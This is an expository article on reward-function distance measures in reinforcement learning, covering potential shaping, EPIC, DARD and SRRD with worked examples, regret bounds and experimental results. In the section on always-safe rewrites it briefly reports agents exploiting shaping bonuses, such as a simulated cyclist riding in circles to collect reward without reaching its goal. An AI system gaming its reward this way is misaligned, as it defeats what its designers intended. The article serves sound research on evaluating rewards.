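# Distance measures that compare reward functions while ignoring shaping

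## When two reward functions count as the same

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns this reward, and it defines what counts as success. People write reward functions by hand, infer them from human demonstrations or ratings, or find them by automated search. Eventually someone needs to know how alike two of them are, such as one found by evolutionary search and one written by a theorist who studies human social behaviour.

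Comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor way to tell how different they are, because a designer can change nearly every number in a reward function without changing how it ranks behaviours. Since 2020, researchers have built distance measures that ignore such rewrites, beginning with EPIC, the subject of the next section. To judge these measures, we first need to know which rewrites are harmless, and in what sense.

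### The setting

The usual model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each step is a transition from a state s to a next state s' after an action a, and the reward function assigns it a number, R(s, a, s'). A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

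The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by powers of the discount factor γ:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return, and the policies at the top are optimal. Regret is the return lost under one reward function by following a policy chosen for another. Unless stated otherwise, what follows assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can reach every state, γ is below 1, and runs never end.

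Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. At each step it can stay or move, and a move always succeeds. The reward R is 1 for any step that ends in the kitchen and 0 for any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting in the hall, an agent that goes to the kitchen and stays there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that alternates between the rooms earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. An agent that never leaves the hall earns 0, so its regret is 10.

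### Three harmless rewrites

Positive scaling is the easy case. Multiply every reward by 3 and every return triples, so no policy overtakes another.

Potential shaping takes more explaining. Pick any function Φ that gives a number, a potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Set Φ to 0 in the hall and −10 in the kitchen, and the constructed example becomes:

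| Step | R | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hall to kitchen | 1 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −8 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 − (−10) = 10 | 10 |
| kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 | 2 |

The rewards in the last column give the same returns from the hall as the original rewards, even though anyone who saw only that column would guess that the designer wanted the agent out of the kitchen. Going to the kitchen and staying there earns −8 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = −8 + 18 = 10. Shuttling between the two rooms earns −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 for each round trip, and 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 in all. Never leaving the hall earns 0.

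The reason is a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel. Over three steps, the shaping terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

= γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Over n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That quantity depends on where the run starts and on nothing the agent does. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, minus the average potential of the starting states, and the ordering survives intact. (In the example the hall has potential 0, so the returns did not shift at all. From the kitchen each would rise by 10.)

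Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. If a run stops after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a potential of zero in every terminal state.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced the third rewrite, S'-redistribution. It changes how reward is spread over the possible next states while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same. In another constructed example, the kitchen door sticks, so a move from the hall succeeds with probability 0.75 and fails with probability 0.25. One reward function gives 2 either way, and another gives 0 for success and 8 for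 failure. Both have an expected value of 2, since 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 2, and expected return depends on these rewards only through their expected value. Redistribution also permits any change to the reward on impossible transitions, because a transition with probability zero adds nothing to the average.

This third rewrite is harmless only if the dynamics stay the same. If the door is oiled so that it never sticks, the first reward function still gives 2 for the move, while the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues proved the much stronger result that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the original reward can be redistributed to have any chosen expected value under the new dynamics.

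### Which rewrites are always safe

Shaping became a subject of study because designers kept adding bonuses to speed up learning, and agents found ways to collect the bonuses without completing the task. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal, without discounting. A designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earns (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the 3 points come from a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step back also loses 3 points, and the round trip earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the bonus. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm in which the problem occurred in practice, with a simulated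 cyclist riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, for any other additive change, there are some reward function and some dynamics for which adding it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics can therefore add only potential shaping without risking a change in the optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first result to Porteus in 1975. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the 1999 result as the standard reference but stresses that it concerns a potential that stays fixed during training.

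The converse covers only changes that are safe to add to *every* reward function. A particular pair of reward functions can rank policies the same way in every environment without being related by shaping and scaling. For example, one reward function might give 3 if action a in state s leads to state x, 1 if it leads to state y, and 0 for everything else, while a second swaps the 3 and the 1. Whatever the dynamics, either both give that action a positive expected reward or both give it zero, and both give zero to everything else, so they rank all policies alike. Yet adding the difference between them to a third reward function could easily change which policies are optimal.

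Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in an environment with known dynamics, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because S'-redistribution uses the dynamics and that theorem concerns a designer who cannot use them.

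The proof uses a representation of policies that is also useful later. Each policy is represented by a list of numbers, one for each state and action, that record how often, on average and with discounting, the policy takes that action in that state. Expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action. Redistribution doesn't change this sum because only expected rewards enter it. Because the sum is linear in the frequencies, two reward functions can rank all policies alike only if one expected return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple corresponds to scaling the reward. The remaining step is to find every reward that adds the same constant to the expected return of all policies, and Skalse and Abate showed by counting dimensions that potential shaping accounts for all of them.

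*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that scaling and shaping the reward correspond exactly to affine changes in the return of single runs, which multiply the return by a positive constant and add a constant.

With three states and two actions, a table of R(s, a, s') has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 entries, but only two numbers' worth of that information affects how the policies rank. Redistribution reduces the 18 entries to 6 expected values. A potential function has one free number per state, so ignoring shaping reduces the 6 to 3. Fixing the scale reduces the 3 to 2.

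### The same best policy, or the same ranking

The 1999 theorem is about optimal policies, while the 2022 theorem is about the whole ordering of policies. Two reward functions that order all policies the same way have the same optimal policies, but the converse is false. Suppose an agent makes one choice among three options. One reward function gives them 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 3, 1 and 2. Both rank the first option highest, but they rank the other two in opposite orders.

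Skalse and colleagues showed that a designer can change a reward function a great deal without changing which policies are optimal. The designer can choose any function Ψ of the state as the new value function, then set the rewards so that, in each state s, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were already optimal and is less than Ψ(s) for all the others. The designer also chooses how much less, so an action that was slightly worse than optimal can become much worse, or the reverse.

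Skalse and colleagues give a reason for a distance to preserve how reward functions rank all policies, not only which policies are optimal. Real learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and the outcome then depends on how the reward function ranks suboptimal policies. Preserving only the optimal policies might be enough if agents always found the optimum in a fixed environment. The case for preserving the entire order seems decisive when comparing an evolved reward with a theorist's, because two accounts of a social motive are different if they disagree about every lapse from ideal conduct, even if they agree on the ideal.

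### Why the obvious comparisons fail

The most direct distance between two reward functions is the L₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects it in a footnote. If R is any reward function that does not rate all policies equally, and ε is a positive number, then εR and −εR order policies in opposite ways, yet the distance between them can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking ε. The L₂ distance also places R far from a large multiple of R, even though both order policies identically.

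In the two-room example with ε = 0.01, the entries of εR over the four possible transitions are 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.01, and those of −εR are 0, −0.01, 0 and −0.01. The distance between them is √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028, yet an agent trained perfectly on −εR never leaves the hall and gets none of the 10 units available under R. The shaped reward in the table ranks policies just as R does, but its entries differ from R's by 0, −9, 10 and 1. Its distance from R is √182 ≈ 13.5, nearly 500 times the distance between εR and −εR, which rank policies in opposite orders.

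Correlation ignores scale and would put εR and −εR at −1, but it is still affected by shaping. Across the same four transitions, weighted equally, R and its shaped version have a correlation of about −0.62, even though they have identical consequences for behaviour.

The alternative to comparing reward values is to train an agent on each reward function and compare how the agents behave. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and report that most earlier work on learned rewards relied on it. It is slow because every comparison needs a full training run. The bigger worry is that it can make equivalent reward functions look different and different ones look equivalent.

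A test that compares the behavior two reward functions produce in one environment can pass a bad reward function. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. Both reward functions lead the agent to A, so the test finds no difference. If A becomes unreachable, the learned reward function leads the agent to C, the state the user likes least. The test missed this disagreement because the agent had no reason to choose between B and C while A was available.

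Judging a reward function by training an agent on it can also lead to rejecting a good reward function. If the agent performs badly, the reward function may be wrong, or the learning algorithm may have failed to optimise a good one, and the agent's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which. This problem also affects equivalent rewards, because shaping can change how fast an agent learns even though it doesn't change the ordering of policies. Two agents trained for the same number of steps, one on R and one on a shaped version of R, may learn different policies.

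A third option is to compare a learned reward function with the true one on a fixed set of test transitions. Skalse and colleagues object in *STARC* that this establishes agreement only on data like the test data. Optimising the learned reward leads an agent towards high-scoring transitions, which the test set may not cover.

### Letting different things be zero apart

To avoid these failures, we need a number computed from the reward functions themselves that is unaffected by harmless rewrites. A metric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly), and is zero only between a thing and itself. A pseudometric relaxes only the last property. Each thing is still at distance zero from itself, but the distance between two different things can also be zero.

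Gleave and colleagues argue that the distance between R and its shaped version should be zero even though they are different functions, which would ordinarily be a defect in a distance measure. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward function is hard to consult. If a stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward function, a candidate that measures 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward function, and nobody has to consult it again.

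Which rewrites a distance should ignore depends on the environment. If the environment is known and will not change, the distance can ignore scaling, shaping and redistribution, and a distance of zero can then mean exactly that two reward functions rank policies the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the STARC distances have this property. If the dynamics are unknown or likely to change, ignoring redistribution is dangerous, as the oiled door showed, and it is safer to ignore only scaling and shaping. EPIC does this, and its formula does not include the dynamics.

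## Computing the EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore scaling and shaping. Computing it takes two steps, neither of which involves training an agent. The first step rewrites each reward function in a standard form, so that all shaped versions of one reward become identical. The second measures how well the two standard forms correlate over a set of transitions.

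The user must supply the two reward functions, the discount factor γ, and three probability distributions. The rewriting step uses a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, and the correlation uses the coverage distribution over transitions.

### Removing the shaping

The canonical form of a reward function R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

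Here S and S' are independent draws from the state distribution, A is a draw from the action distribution, and E is the average over all three. S' does not depend on the environment's dynamics, so the formula uses rewards for transitions that may be impossible.

The formula is easier to read with an abbreviation. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action and landing in a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. Then

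C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

The two middle terms are potential shaping, with m as the potential. The last term is a constant, which also counts as shaping, so C(R) gives the same ranking of policies as R. Under C(R), every state has an average reward of zero. Only one shaped version of R has that property, so C(R) can serve as the standard form.

We can see that shaping drops out by replacing R with R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and following the added amount through each term. E[Φ] denotes the average potential of a random state.

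| Term | Extra amount due to shaping | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | |
| E[γR(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ] − γΦ(s') | the potential of the next state |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ] + Φ(s) | the potential of the current state |
| −E[γR(S, A, S')] | −γ²E[Φ] + γE[Φ] | the leftover averages, and any constant in R |

The extra amounts add up to zero whatever distribution S and S' come from, but it must be the same for both, since otherwise their average potentials could differ.

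The choice of distribution still matters for rewards that are not equivalent. Gleave and colleagues calculated that an error of size λ in the reward for a single transition, from x by action u to x', can change the correction that canonicalisation adds by up to λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x'), where P is the probability of drawing that state or action. With 100 equally likely states and 10 equally likely actions, this is about λ/1000. If the distribution puts nearly all its weight on a few states, one wrong reward among them can shift the whole canonical form. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions.

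### A worked example

This constructed example has two states, γ = 0.5, and a reward of 1 for entering state 2. The reward doesn't depend on the action, so the example omits actions. Both states are equally likely, as are the four transitions. A second reward adds shaping to the first, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4.

| Transition | R | Shaping term | Shaped reward R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
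| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |

We first compare R and R' without canonicalising them. R has mean 0.5, so its deviations are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. R' has mean −0.5 and deviations 0.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −0.5. The products of the paired deviations sum to −0.25 + 1.75 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 3. The squared deviations sum to 1 for R and 25 for R'. The correlation ρ is 3/√(1 × 25) = 0.6, and the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is √(0.4/2) ≈ 0.447, which makes the two rewards look far apart even though they are equivalent.

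The next step is to canonicalise both reward functions. For R, the average reward on leaving either state is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so m(1) = m(2) = M = 0.5, and the correction to every entry is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5. For R', m(1) = (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, m(2) = (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5 and M = −0.5, so −γM adds 0.25 to every entry.

| Transition | C(R) | C(R') |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 0.75 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.5 |
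| 1 to 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 − 1.25 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −4 + 0.75 + 2.5 + 0.25 = −0.5 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 − 1.25 + 2.5 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

The two columns match, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

A reward of 1 for changing state and 0 for staying put has the values 0, 1, 1, 0 in the same order, and its canonical form is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5. The products with C(R) are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which sum to zero, so the distance from R is √(1/2) ≈ 0.707. A reward for entering state 1 has the canonical form 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, which is the negative of C(R), so its distance from R is 1.

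### Reading the number

The Pearson distance does not depend on the scale of the rewards, because correlation does not. It equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after each is standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. Gleave and colleagues use this to prove the triangle inequality.

Small distances are easy to misread because the distance D does not change in proportion to the correlation ρ. Since ρ = 1 − 2D², a correlation of 0.99 already gives a distance of 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22. Unrelated rewards have correlations near zero, so their distances cluster around 0.707. A distance of 0.7 therefore means that two rewards have nothing in common, not that they are 70 per cent of the way to being opposites.

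If a reward depends only on the state the agent enters, as in the example, canonicalisation just subtracts a constant from it. Pearson distance ignores constants, so when two rewards both have this form, EPIC is the Pearson distance between their raw values. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses such a shortcut, a closed-form function of the correlation for state-only rewards, to score predicted rewards against true ones along each recorded run. The shortcut fails if either reward includes shaping, because the shaping term depends on both the current state and the next. Applied to R and R' above, it would give 0.447 instead of 0.

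### Estimating the distance from samples

A program can compute these averages exactly in a small environment, but it has to estimate them from samples in a large or continuous one. Gleave and colleagues do this as follows.

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of state and action pairs (x, u) from the state and action distributions.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate m(s') by averaging R(s', u, x) over the second batch, and m(s) by averaging R(s, u, x). Add γ times the first average to R(s, a, s') and subtract the second.
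4. Do the same for the other reward function, and compute the Pearson distance between the two resulting lists.

The procedure leaves out the constant γM, which has no effect on a correlation. It uses the same second batch for every transition, so the shaping terms cancel exactly, apart from a constant, however small that batch is. Sampling error can therefore distort the distance between two different rewards, but it cannot add distance between a reward and its shaped version.

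Computing time grows with the product of the two batch sizes. With 32,768 samples in each, the program evaluates each reward about a billion times. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons in a simple simulated task on one workstation. The full version, repeated with 30 random seeds, took 6,738 seconds, a little under two hours. A quick version with 4,096 samples per batch and three seeds took 17 seconds, and its widest 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken over four hours.

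Later work often uses smaller batches. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, estimated the canonicalisation averages from 1,024 samples, using a version of the formula that, like the example above, has no actions. The random pairing of states in step 3 is a harder problem than batch size. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that many of these pairs look nothing like a learned reward's training data, so the reward's values there may be meaningless.

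### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem in Gleave and colleagues' paper connects the distance to regret. Suppose one agent follows a policy that is optimal for R_A, and another follows a policy that is optimal for R_B. The second agent's regret under R_A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ (1 − γ)⁻¹ × (the EPIC distance between R_A and R_B).

‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the reward over the coverage distribution. The factor (1 − γ)⁻¹ comes from summing the discounted errors over an infinite horizon. The constant 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The first 2 appears because the proof compares returns under both rewards, the second because EPIC is half the distance between the standardised rewards, and the 4 because canonicalising can make a reward up to four times as large.

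K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two optimal agents do. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's coverage probability must be at least each optimal agent's probability of making that transition at that step. If an optimal agent is certain to make some transition at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 1 per cent, K is at least 100. If the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of zero, no K is large enough and the theorem does not apply. A uniform distribution over all transitions always works, with K no greater than the number of states squared times the number of actions.

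The two-state example shows how loose the bound is. Let R_A be the reward for entering state 2 and R_B the reward for changing state, with both agents starting in state 1. The best policy for R_A goes to state 2 and stays there, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The best policy for R_B alternates between the states and earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … ≈ 1.33 under R_A, so the regret is about 0.67. With K = 4 and both ‖R_A‖₂ and the distance equal to √0.5, the bound is 16 × 4 × 0.707 × 2 × 0.707 = 64. No policy in this world can have a regret above 2, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.022.

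The theorem seems best read as a statement about limits, that regret goes to zero as the distance does, under any dynamics for which the coverage is adequate. It does not give a usable estimate of lost return from a measured distance of 0.2. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds, if the rewards vary smoothly. Skalse and colleagues prove in *STARC* that EPIC lacks a stronger guarantee, which would limit regret as a share of the returns available.

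The EPIC distance equals half the distance between standardised rewards only if the coverage distribution draws its states and actions independently from the same distributions that canonicalisation uses. The published proof of the bound relies on this equality. Transitions recorded from a moving agent do not meet the independence condition, because the next state depends on the current one, so the theorem as proved does not cover most practical uses of EPIC.

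The EPIC distance does not give a matching lower bound on regret. If an environment sends the agent to a random state whatever action it takes, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards, however far apart they are. Two rewards with a large EPIC distance could lead to different behaviour in some environments, but they may not in a given one.

### Rewards that agree until the floor is slippery

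Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-cell grid. Two of their reward functions, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, so training an agent on each would show no difference. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

The best policies for Cliff and Path differ when the floor is slippery and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Cliff has a penalty of 4 for falling off an edge beside the direct route, so its best policy, unlike Path's, is to walk along the top row, well away from the edge, despite a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance reflects this difference without any simulation of slipping because it directly compares the rewards for falling. In the same grid, a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it look very different but have a distance of exactly 0.

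### Two simpler alternatives

A correlation over canonicalised rewards is not the only way to ignore shaping, and Gleave and colleagues built two baselines to compare it with.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) skips canonicalisation. It computes the return of each complete run in a set under both rewards, then takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. If all runs start in the same state and never end, shaping shifts every return by the same −Φ(s₀), which doesn't affect the correlation. If the starting states vary, the shift varies between runs. Shaping both rewards with the same huge potential, which differs between starting states, then makes their returns correlate almost perfectly, whatever the original rewards were. If the two potentials have opposite signs, the correlation is close to −1 instead.

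Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the scaled and shaped versions of R_A for the one whose values are closest to those of R_B. It divides the remaining gap by the gap found when R_A is replaced by a reward of zero everywhere, which gives a result between 0 and 1. Except in small environments, the search needs a neural network to represent the potential and gradient descent to adjust it, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the optimisation works. NPEC is also not symmetric, so the distance from R_A to R_B can differ from the distance from R_B to R_A.

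The test used PointMass, a simulated task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward gives 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, another is a shaped version of it, and a third is minus the distance from the origin. Each comes with and without a penalty for effort. For the equivalent pairs, EPIC gave distances below 0.001. For one such pair, NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56, both closer to the value for unrelated rewards than to the value for equivalent ones. NPEC failed because the optimisation did not find the right potential, and ERC failed because the agent's starting position is random. NPEC was also the slowest, taking over eight hours for the 25 comparisons.

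ERC did better than EPIC in one case, Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot either runs or does backflips. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, so it missed the similarity between rewards that favoured the same direction of travel. ERC gave those pairs smaller distances. Gleave and colleagues still advise against using ERC alone, because shaping can badly distort its distances.

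### Does the distance predict what agents achieve?

The regret bound is too loose to show whether EPIC is useful in practice, so testing that requires training agents. Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from data generated with the true reward. They then measured each function's distance from the true reward, using transitions from an agent moving at random, and trained new agents on each function.

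The first learned reward came from regression on the true reward values, and the second from comparisons between pairs of short runs. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other on both state and action. The returns below are measured with the true reward and averaged over nine training runs. Values closer to zero are better. The wall is in a different place in the unseen maze, so a policy from the training maze runs into it.

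| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance separates the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes, even though it used data from only the first maze. A distance of 0.776 means a correlation of about −0.2, so it is unsurprising that agents trained on that reward did badly. AIRL also trains a policy alongside each reward, and those policies did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so an evaluation based on them would have accepted both rewards.

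The finer ranking is less convincing. In the unseen maze, the comparison-based reward did better than the regression reward despite being further from the true reward. It also did better than the true reward, by more than chance would explain given the confidence intervals. No measure of distance from the true reward could predict that. Four rewards in two well-separated groups are also weak evidence for a general relationship, although Gleave and colleagues found that distance and regret moved together during the training of the reward models as well. The result also depends on which transitions are sampled. A fifth reward, Mirage, was designed to produce misleadingly small distances, and it appeared close to the true reward on random-policy data.

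Two later experiments support the link. Adeniji and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a library of skills, each learned with its own reward function. For each new task, they chose the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. On a pushing task, their best version of this method scored 80.2 before any further training, compared with 74.3 for the best of ten random skills tried in the environment and 51.5 for a single random skill. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret.

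The link is probably weaker when a search finds the reward by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The paper uses EPIC for a different purpose, as further evidence that later revisions mainly tune the weights of existing terms and make few large structural changes.

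The PointMaze rewards were learned from data about the true reward, so closeness to it was a fair test of whether learning had worked. The language model, by contrast, is not given the benchmark's reward, and most of these systems keep whichever code trains the best agents. Many rewards far from the benchmark's own could train such agents, which is consistent with the regret bound because it guarantees low regret only when the distance is small. A search also keeps an evolved reward because its agents score well, so we should not expect the reward's distance from a coded drive model to predict that score.

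Researchers still use EPIC when a true reward is available for comparison. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that compute rewards from images and a written task description. Fine-tuning reduced these models' EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment tested. Because EPIC ignores shaping, the paper can argue that the rewards themselves improved, and that the better policies did not result only from shaping that made learning easier.

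## Impossible and unsampled transitions: DARD and SRRD

EPIC averages rewards over random transitions, most of which cannot happen. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make at most 400 of these transitions, so about 99 per cent of the rewards used in EPIC's correction are for impossible ones.

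That is harmless, and even useful, when both rewards are formulas with sensible values everywhere, because the comparison still holds if the dynamics change. But a learned reward's values for impossible transitions may be meaningless, such as the value that a neural network trained on a home robot's real movements gives for teleporting across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al.) introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) for this case. A file of recorded rewards contains no values for unrecorded transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for such files.

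### One wrong value can spoil the comparison

In a constructed example, an agent in a corridor of five cells moves one cell left or right at each step. Walking into the wall at either end leaves it where it is, so there are ten possible transitions. The true reward is 1 for any step that ends in cell 5. A learned reward matches it except on the jump from cell 1 to cell 5, where it gives 16 instead of 1. The agent can't make that jump, so the two rewards give every policy the same return.

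Let γ be 0.5 and let all five states be equally likely. The error raises m(1), the average reward for going from cell 1 to a random cell, by 15/5 = 3. Canonicalisation subtracts m(s) and adds γm(s'), which changes three of the ten possible transitions:

- staying in cell 1 changes by −3 + 1.5 = −1.5
- moving from cell 1 to cell 2 changes by −3
- moving from cell 2 to cell 1 changes by +1.5

Over the ten transitions, the products of the paired deviations now sum to 2.2, and the squared deviations sum to 1.6 for the true reward and 15.4 for the learned one. The correlation is 2.2/√(1.6 × 15.4) ≈ 0.44, so the EPIC distance is about 0.53, although it should be zero for anyone who cares only about this corridor.

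### How DARD chooses its next states

DARD keeps the form of EPIC's correction but draws next states from a transition model, which predicts what follows a given state and action. The model can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded transitions. The transformed reward is

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state the model predicts after s, and S'' is a state it predicts after s'. The term R(s, A, S') therefore averages the rewards for moves the agent could make from s, and R(s', A, S'') does the same for s'. Adding shaping to R changes each term as follows, where E[Φ] again means an average potential.

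| Term | Extra amount due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S'') | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')] |

The extra amounts sum to zero. The last row shows why DARD cannot avoid unlikely transitions altogether. The first three rows leave two average potentials, one for S' and one for S'', and the last row removes both using a reward for going from S' to S''. But S'' is a state that could follow s', so it may not be reachable from S' in one step.

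These transitions are at least close to real ones. In the corridor, S' and S'' are never more than three cells apart, so DARD never evaluates the jump from cell 1 to cell 5, and the distance between the two rewards is 0. In a corridor of 100 cells, S' and S'' would still be at most three cells apart, whereas two cells drawn at random, as in EPIC, are about 33 apart on average. A wrong value on a jump of two or three cells could still affect the DARD distance.

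The last term also means that DARD takes a lot of computation. In EPIC the corresponding term is a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation, but in DARD it varies with s and s'. Wulfe and colleagues used 64 actions in one environment, so this term alone needed 64 × 64 = 4,096 reward values for each of 100,000 sampled transitions, about 410 million in all. They spread the actions evenly over the available range because an agent in training may try any of them.

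The cancellation works for any transition model, even a wrong one, so a bad model cannot make a reward and its shaped version look different. But if the model predicts impossible next states, DARD picks up the noise it was meant to avoid. If it never predicts some possible next states, DARD may miss a disagreement between rewards. For example, a driving model trained on data with almost no collisions might never predict one, and two rewards that differ only on collisions could then look equivalent. Collisions in the coverage data would still reveal the difference, because DARD also uses the reward for each sampled transition.

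### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm must bring its tip to a target. They compared several rewards with the true one, trained an agent on each, and measured the agent's return under the true reward. They repeated this process five times.

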